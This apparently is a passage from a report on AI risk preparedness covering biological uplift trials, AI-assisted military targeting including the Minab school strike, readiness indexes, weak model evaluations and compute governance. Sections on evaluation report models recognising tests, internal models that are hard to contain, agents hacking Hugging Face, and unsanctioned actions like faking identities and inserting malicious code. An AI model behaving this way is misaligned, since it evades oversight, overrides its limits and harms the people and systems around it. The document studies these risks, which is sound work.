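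Someone who gets past a filter still has physical work to do. They need materials, a suitable laboratory and manual skills that written instructions convey poorly, and they have to test whether the result works. Each step takes time and gives suppliers or the police a chance to notice. These obstacles matter less to governments. US intelligence agencies think several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, which already have staff and buildings. These programmes would gain most from better ideas and analysis, while a lone novice would first need help with laboratory work.

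### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques to two groups. One group could use the web and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety filters, and the other had only the web. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They tried to make a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

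Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

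The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, raising the share of participants who finished from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

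The result is weak evidence about experts, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and about the much stronger models of late 2026. It is also weak evidence about people who have practised with AI for months, since participants got four hours of training in its use. On the other hand, the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they simplified some tasks. A real novice would also have had to obtain the equipment and materials and do the tasks in full.

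### Two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risks. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. OpenAI's 2025 framework drew a similar line between "High" and "Critical". The lower threshold is mostly about how many people could cause harm, and the higher one about how bad the harm could be.

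Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, places the model above CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, the company reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 because that model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 (*System Card* for Opus 5.5, 2026). In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

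The Mythos 5.2 tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), are newer than the Hong trial and included people with real expertise. Participants had 16 hours for a research task. In one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. These are opinions and estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

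Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance. He also wants Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed the threshold. A simple example shows why a sudden change is plausible. Suppose a project has five steps, and a team with a model succeeds at each of the first four 90% of the time but at the fifth, which takes good judgement, only 2% of the time. The whole project then succeeds 1.3% of the time. Improving the first four steps to 99% raises that only to 1.9%, but if a new model instead raises the fifth to 50%, the project succeeds about a third of the time. Earlier modest improvements would give little warning of that increase.

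The threshold may also be too narrow. Since August, it has covered only the replacement of scarce experts, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries about other routes to a new weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but criticises how much the conclusion depends on a few experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

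Thresholds and filters restrain only the models that a company runs itself. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months on most tests. If the lag in biology is similar, anyone can already download a model about as capable as the first ones Anthropic released with these filters, in May 2025. The Hong trial, which used models from that period, gives some reassurance about novices. The next open-weight models will be more capable, so defences outside the companies matter more each year.

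### Checking DNA orders and watching for outbreaks

Researchers routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, have agreed to do both and say they have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. The rest belongs to companies that have made no such promise. In 2024 the US government required federally funded buyers to use companies that screen orders, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for a revision of that rule.

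AI protein design makes the comparison harder because a new sequence may fold into a familiar shape without resembling anything on the list. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that screening software had missed many redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They had warned the software's makers before publishing, and updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

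If prevention fails, the next defence is early detection. Hospitals usually notice an outbreak when several patients have the same unexplained illness. Wastewater testing can detect an infection before many people see a doctor, and by 2024 the US monitoring network covered about 40% of the population. But most sites test only for a short list of known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal a new one, but it costs more. Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 16 days earlier means facing a sixteenth as many cases.

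### Why a vaccine is slower than a patch

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on January 11, 2020. Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2, 326 days after the sequence was published. An AI that designed a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved only two of those 326 days. AI would help more if it could predict which candidates will fail in trials, or help researchers prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance.

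Most of the remaining time went into testing and manufacturing. Doctors need to know a vaccine is safe before they give it, because they can't remove it from a patient the way a software company can withdraw a bad patch. People also have to manufacture every dose, keep it cold and inject it, while a company can copy a patch to millions of machines in hours, even if many owners are slow to install it. A year after Britain's decision, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

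CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut the 326 days to 100. That would be a huge improvement but still too slow on its own. Ten cases that double every four days would grow to more than 300 million in 100 days if nothing slowed the spread. If masks, ventilation and isolation stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be 320 cases. These measures don't depend on knowing the pathogen, so a hospital can stock masks and improve its ventilation years before an outbreak, whereas the final vaccine can't be made until the virus is identified.

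## Faster military decisions in attack and defence

A vaccine takes months mainly because people have to test and make it. Military strikes also involve slow physical work, but much of the delay between spotting a target and hitting it comes from handling information, which AI can do much faster.

### From sensor data to a strike

"Kill chain" is the military term for the steps in a strike. The US version has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, an analyst finds a possible missile launcher in a satellite image. Others fix its exact position and track it as it moves. Planners choose a weapon and a unit, check that the target is lawful and ask a commander for approval. The unit then engages the launcher, and analysts assess the damage.

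AI mostly speeds up the steps that consist of reading and matching data. The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir makes for the Pentagon, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The system also works out which unit is best placed to strike and proposes munitions and a direction of attack. It doesn't shorten a missile's flight time, so a cruise missile that flies at 880 kilometres an hour still needs an hour to reach a target 880 kilometres away.

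Suppose a missile strike takes ten hours: six for analysis, two for planning, one for human review and one for the missile's flight. Review is a tenth of the total. If AI cuts analysis and planning to five minutes, the strike takes just over two hours, and review is nearly half of that. A commander who wants to strike even faster can then cut little except the review.

### When defenders have only seconds

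Defenders often can't choose how quickly they must act. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a low-flying missile 27 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in 90 seconds. If the crew take 60 seconds to identify it and decide to fire, 30 seconds remain to stop it. If software does that work in 10 seconds, 80 remain, which may allow a second shot if the first misses. Drones are slower but can come in groups. Ten small drones that appear 3 kilometres away at 50 metres per second leave a crew one minute, or six seconds per drone.

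Navies have used automatic guns for decades. The American Phalanx can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a person approving each shot. Its use is easier to justify than an automatic attack on a city, because the gun fires at fast objects heading for the ship, usually over open water.

AI also gets warnings to pilots sooner. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of US Air Force special operations credits AI with cutting the time threat intelligence takes to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers 200 kilometres in 20 minutes but only 500 metres in three seconds, so the old warnings could arrive after the aircraft had passed the threat.

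### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. According to the Washington Institute, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven, and The Decoder reports that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI had compressed work that used to take hours or days into seconds.

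The number of targets hit is a poor measure of success. By July, Cooper had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

Fast decisions can also be inaccurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since then. But the war's best-known mistake came from a wrong label in a database, which even perfect image recognition would not correct.

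### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children, though published counts differ.

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the most detailed account, which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review gave to Bloomberg. US databases listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. But by 2017, walls and separate entrances apparently cut the school off from the base next door, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The outdated record went into Maven, which recommended the site as a target for the first day.

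O'Connor lists outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and ignored warnings among the causes that US officials gave the press. But the best-documented warning seems to have been lost rather than ignored. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw the note.

Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. These accounts are compatible, because Maven may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform. Palantir has since added such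 a check, which has reportedly caught some anomalies.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). They are probably right, but someone can make the final decision without checking much.

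The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). Members of Congress say the investigator submitted a first version of the report in April and Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. The Pentagon had not published its findings as of November 26, so what the public knows about AI's role comes mainly from anonymous officials.

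In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and had therefore committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. US officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

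### How much judgement fits into 86 seconds

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working nonstop would have about 29 minutes per target, and twenty each working one eight-hour shift would have less than ten.

Nobody has published the review times. Planners can examine targets weeks before a war, so they may have had longer. But Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack left less time for extra confirmation, and that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes.

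More time would not necessarily have saved the school, because a reviewer who studies an outdated record for half an hour may well reach the same wrong conclusion as one who glances at it. A useful check requires independent information, which was easy to find because the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. At five minutes each, such checks on 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or one day's work for ten or eleven people. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Torpey, and no such team reviewed the Minab site before the launch. The lack of staff may have mattered as much as the speed of the software.

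People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions and stop looking for evidence against them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with students in a simple flight simulation, where some had a computer aid and others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

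Soldiers have made similar mistakes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and a US aircraft, killing three people. The US Defense Science Board found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. Training can probably reduce this over-reliance. When Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with an AI's help, people who knew a little about AI over-relied on it most, and those who knew a lot did so less.

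AI can also endanger people whom human observers would have overlooked. During a US raid in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm workers and maimed a third, according to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced civilian harm. Civilian deaths rose when the military introduced AI, but this is only weak evidence that Maven increased the harm, because the intensity of the fighting and the rules for strikes can change at the same time.

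Even if AI makes each strike more accurate, it can increase the number of mistakes. Planners who approve 100 targets a day with a 2% error rate make two mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate but raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day, they make ten.

### Less time for diplomacy

Faster targeting may also make wars more likely to start or spread. Suppose two rivals can each destroy the other's missile launchers but need six hours to find and hit them. After a false alarm, their leaders have hours to telephone each other. If one side cuts its time to ten minutes, the other may fear losing its launchers before it can decide what to do. It then has a reason to speed up its own attacks, or to let local commanders fire without approval. Each change makes sense for the side that makes it, but together they leave both sides only minutes to talk after a false alarm.

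An incident earlier in 2026 shows how an AI error could set off such a crisis. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after discovering that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN, which cited four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Officials had time to find the mistake because it takes a while to intercept a ship, but they might not have had enough time with a missile.

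The opposing argument is that better information prevents errors like these. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. Software that pointed out the contradiction might have saved the passengers. Central Command has drawn a similar lesson from Minab and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

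Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think. If a missile will land in 30 minutes and analysts need 20 to identify it, leaders have ten minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, they have 28.

The two arguments differ over how people will use the time that AI saves. Defenders must respond before a missile arrives, so they can use any time saved on analysis to think. Attackers usually set their own deadline, and they can use the time to check targets or to hit more of them. In Iran they seem to have mostly hit more targets. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to protect civilians, and so don't get them.

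### Rules on autonomous weapons

The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, whether a person or a program proposed it. Rules specific to AI are newer and mostly concern autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon revised its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, and its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. It exempts some human-supervised defences of ships and bases from the senior review, because they may have only seconds to react. Maven is not an autonomous weapon under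 this definition, since people decide whether to strike, so the review offers no protection against a mistake like Minab.

No international treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus, so one country can block an agreement. An expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement, which would bind only the countries that joined it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks in New York, which creates political pressure but no legal limit. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents affirmed, in a political statement rather than a treaty, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

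AI companies set some limits through their contracts. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk over the dispute just before the war. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, made at about the same time, rules out using its AI to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. How much this forbids depends on the policy, which does not define "appropriate" judgement. Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons a year earlier.

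A single company's refusal has limited effect if the Pentagon can switch to another model. A US government legal brief revealed that the Pentagon was also using xAI's Grok in Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*. Anthropic's refusal covers weapons that attack without human approval, so it did not prevent Claude from suggesting targets to officers who had very little time to check them.

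## How readiness is measured, and what the measures show

Readiness for AI depends largely on how long people need to put a defence in place, but most published measures are scores for laws, skills and equipment, or the judgements of experts. Public information about US strikes in Iran has a similar gap, since it includes the number of targets struck but not how long anyone spent checking them.

### Country scores

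The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries and has four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The data come from eight institutions and include official statistics and opinion surveys. They describe 2023, so they predate the models that now worry security agencies. On a scale from 0 to 1, Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.63 and India 0.49, according to NDTV.

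Most of these components describe how easily a country could use AI, so the World Bank treats the index as a measure of readiness to adopt and integrate it. The same strengths can increase exposure to attacks. A country that runs its hospitals, taxes and payments online should score well, but a software attack could stop all three. Paper records aren't vulnerable to such an attack, though a country that relies on them scores badly. A country with many engineers can also repair its systems faster, so a single score mixes both effects.

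The regulation component has a different weakness. ICTworks reports that 48% of countries scored zero for national AI policies. Rwanda does far better than its income would suggest, and the World Bank points to its Responsible AI Office and privacy laws. Both are useful, but we can't tell from them how long a Rwandan hospital would need to recover from an attack.

The *Government AI Readiness Index* from the consultancy Oxford Insights comes closer to the question. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assess 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. The resilience pillar includes whether a government monitors and prepares for new threats to national security. But the index as a whole measures how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, so protection against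 threats is only part of the score.

The United States ranks first in the Oxford Insights ranking. China ranks eighth, up from 23rd a year earlier, but Oxford Insights changed the question and the method in the same year, so the jump may not be real progress. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher, because outsiders can see little of what its government does. China was sixth in the December version, which Cruz (2025) reported before Oxford Insights replaced it. China ranks 31st in the IMF's index.

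Averages also hide weak points. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt has a perfect 100 for policy capacity but only 57.5 overall. Suppose the six pillars count equally. One country scores 90 on five of them and 30 on resilience, while another scores 75 on all six. The first averages 80 and ranks higher, but the second would probably better withstand a wave of attacks.

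The Covid-19 pandemic tested an older index. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their preparedness for epidemics and put the United States first and Britain second. New Zealand, ranked 35th, then had far fewer Covid-19 deaths per person than either. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age and unreported deaths and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, but the United States did much worse than expected from its score. An index of this kind can be roughly right overall and still badly wrong about a particular country, partly because it measures what a government has and not whether its leaders will use it in time.

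### What expert panels found

Expert panels produce a judgement instead of a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which came out in February, reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. Among its more worrying findings are that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and that test results from before a release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their frontier models, but there is still little evidence of how well such safeguards work in practice.

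Every five years, a new panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) answers the same standing questions, so readers can compare answers over time. The third edition, *AI Goes Mainstream*, appeared in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's findings that governance is fragmented, that states agree on little about its direction, and that the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy AI. Military AI, which the panel describes as hypothetical not long ago, is now a transformative force in active conflicts. Stanford HAI, which administers the study, says AI "has outrun both expectations and governance".

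In a talk announced in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the panel's chair, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, also looked back at its predecessors' forecasts and discussed why insiders had underestimated in 2021 how far scaling would go. The new edition could prove to have underestimated scaling too. It describes scaling as running into limits of data and computing power, but twelve days after its release OpenAI published the record in which pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since February. Better methods may explain much of that fall, so the two don't flatly contradict each other. Even so, the panel reports only every five years, so its assessments will usually lag behind developments in the field.

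Stanford's annual AI Index relies more on counting. Its co-chairs describe a field "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt" (quoted in Stark Insider, 2026). Reported AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in a year, and only half of US middle and high schools have AI policies. The 55% rise in incidents is hard to interpret because it could reflect more harm, more use or more attention from journalists. If use doubled over the same year, incidents fell by about a fifth relative to use. The count also doesn't measure how quickly anyone recovered.

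All three projects suggest that institutions in general are behind, but they are not independent evidence, because they draw on much of the same research. They are weaker evidence of how far behind any particular institution is.

### Whether evaluators can judge the models

Companies also assess their own models. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to detect further improvement.

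The same problem had already affected Anthropic's February report. Most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a group that small, the result shifts by about six percentage points if one person changes their mind.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the August report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left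 out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A safety argument that depends on a model's weakness stops holding as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic included Model 2 in its assessment, but the next model will need a new assessment.

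Simple arithmetic shows why rare misbehaviour is hard to rule out. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, and evaluators watch it do 1,000 tasks. The chance that they see even one case is

*1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%*

If the model recognises nine tests in ten as tests and behaves well in those, only 100 tasks can reveal bad behaviour, and the chance of seeing any drops to 1%. Yet a company that gives the model a million tasks a day would have about 100 dangerous cases each day. Evaluators can improve their odds by searching for situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, but they have to guess which situations those are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

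In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, outsiders can hardly tell whether training made it safer or merely taught it to pass. Bank auditors can rely on a long-standing agreement about what counts as a debt, but AI evaluators have no such agreement, so they end up judging how persuasive a company's argument is.

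More access helps, but it doesn't supply the missing standards. The October review drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much more non-public data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. The second review again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months late. Most estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind the frontier, so such a delay could use up much or all of the time the threshold was meant to provide.

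### What the companies' own staff fear

People who work with unreleased models may see things that outside evaluators don't. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

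OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal models, because an AI agent that writes much of a company's code has many opportunities to do damage even if no one outside the company uses it.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described concern among researchers after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. Britain's AISI had also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies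 keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

This evidence is hard to weigh. "Many" employees might be most of the safety researchers or a small share of the whole workforce, and those who talk to journalists are probably not typical. But staff have good financial reasons to want the next model released, so their worry is more informative than the same worry from a competitor. The documented incidents are stronger evidence than the general mood, because other people can examine what the models did.

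### Laws that arrive after the models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most ambitious AI law so far. Its strictest duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, to high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Companies would have to manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight. Six days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

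Industry's best argument for the delay was that the technical standards for compliance were not ready and some member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. A hospital supplier could have spent a year on documents and then found that the final standard required something else. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause and warned that unclear, overlapping rules would hurt Europe's competitiveness.

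Civil rights groups objected that people turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system would have no protection during the delay. They also feared that a postponement would reward the companies that had prepared least and lead everyone to expect another one. A rule that nobody knows how to follow protects few people. But if the rule is delayed until standards exist, the people who write the standards control the timetable, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate.

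AI could advance a lot during the sixteen-month postponement. METR estimated that the length of task frontier models can handle had been doubling every four months. If that pace continued throughout the postponement, the length would double four times, for example from three hours on the original date in August 2026 to 48 hours when the duties begin. The EU would then apply rules proposed in 2021 to models that were hard to foresee at the time. However, these duties mostly concern fairness and product safety. They would have done little against the software attacks or biological misuse described in earlier chapters, and the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

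Not all AI developers want slower rules. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for binding regulation, contrasting AI's "lightning pace" with policy that is "moving very slowly", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. The companies giving such warnings are still releasing larger models and preparing to sell shares, according to the same article.

### What the public expects

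Governments find it easier to spend money on a threat that voters expect. *The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, 2026) reports surveys from August 2026 in which 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so the 52-point gap is mostly a disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The AI Index found a similar 50-point gap between experts and the public on whether AI will help people do their jobs.

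Anthropic's staff may well be too optimistic about their product. They chose to work there, many own a stake in its success, and those who answered the survey may be the most enthusiastic. But they also see models that the public does not, and the insiders of 2021 were not optimistic enough.

If the staff are right, the public's doubts reduce the time left to prepare. Suppose a city needs four years to replace the controllers in its waterworks, and AI will be able to attack them in five. A council that believes the danger is 15 years away may spend the money on roads this year and next, leaving three years for a four-year job. If the staff are wrong, the same council has saved money by waiting. However, a Nobel-level discovery is not itself a threat, and someone who doubts that AI will make one may still worry a great deal about fraud.

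### Testing the response itself

Exercises can reveal weaknesses that indexes miss. In October 2016, the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of its response to a severe flu pandemic, with more than 900 participants. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were insufficient. Three years later, the Global Health Security Index ranked Britain second in the world. The exercise was a much better guide to Britain's readiness, but the government had not carried out many of its recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. A good test therefore also has to check whether the problems found in the last one were fixed.

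For AI, an exercise could start with a hospital switching off its patient records on a day not announced to staff. Doctors would be ready to stop the test if patients were at risk. Observers would time how long staff take to notice the problem, isolate the affected machines, switch to paper records to continue treatment, and restore the data from backups. Planners could then compare the result, in hours or days, with the time an attacker needs.

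Real incidents provide the same numbers but do more damage. In March 2021, criminals got into the network of Ireland's health service when an employee opened a malicious file. They set off their ransomware on May 14, 57 days later. The consultancy PwC found that staff had missed several warnings during that time. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but restoring the systems still took about four months. No one could have worked out the 57-day delay or the four-month recovery from a list of Ireland's laws or engineers.

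The slowest organisations matter more than the average. If nine hospitals recover in two days and the tenth takes 60, the average is about eight days, which describes none of them. A useful report would give the median and the slowest tenth separately. After the PHP fixes of October, a security agency could have collected such figures on a large scale by scanning public websites every day and recording how many in each sector were still vulnerable.

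AI companies could take similar tests. The organisation Guidelight AI Standards graded five of them on their published plans for containing a model that escapes their control. OpenAI got the best mark, 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described its steps, according to ZURB. Anthropic and Meta came last. The grades cover only what the companies have published, and a lawyer quoted in the same account said they publish so little because a specific promise that a company fails to keep could count as deceptive marketing. A drill would avoid that problem. An outside evaluator could announce without warning that a particular model has escaped, time how long the staff take to find and stop every copy, and publish the time without revealing their methods.

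## Using computing power as a point of regulation

A containment drill can only test a model that already exists. To act earlier, regulators need something they can observe while a company is still planning or training a model, and computing power is the obvious candidate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that large-scale computing is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, that it depends on very few suppliers, and that no other input to AI does well on all four counts.

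### Why chips are easier to control than code

A large training run is hard to hide. It needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings as big as several football fields, with cooling equipment and a power supply that usually require permits. An owner could put such a site underground or inside a factory, but that would cost more. Even a clear satellite image doesn't show what the chips are being used for, so regulators also need reports from the owners, which raises privacy concerns.

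Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users. It is also limited, since two customers can't use the same chip time at once. But anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

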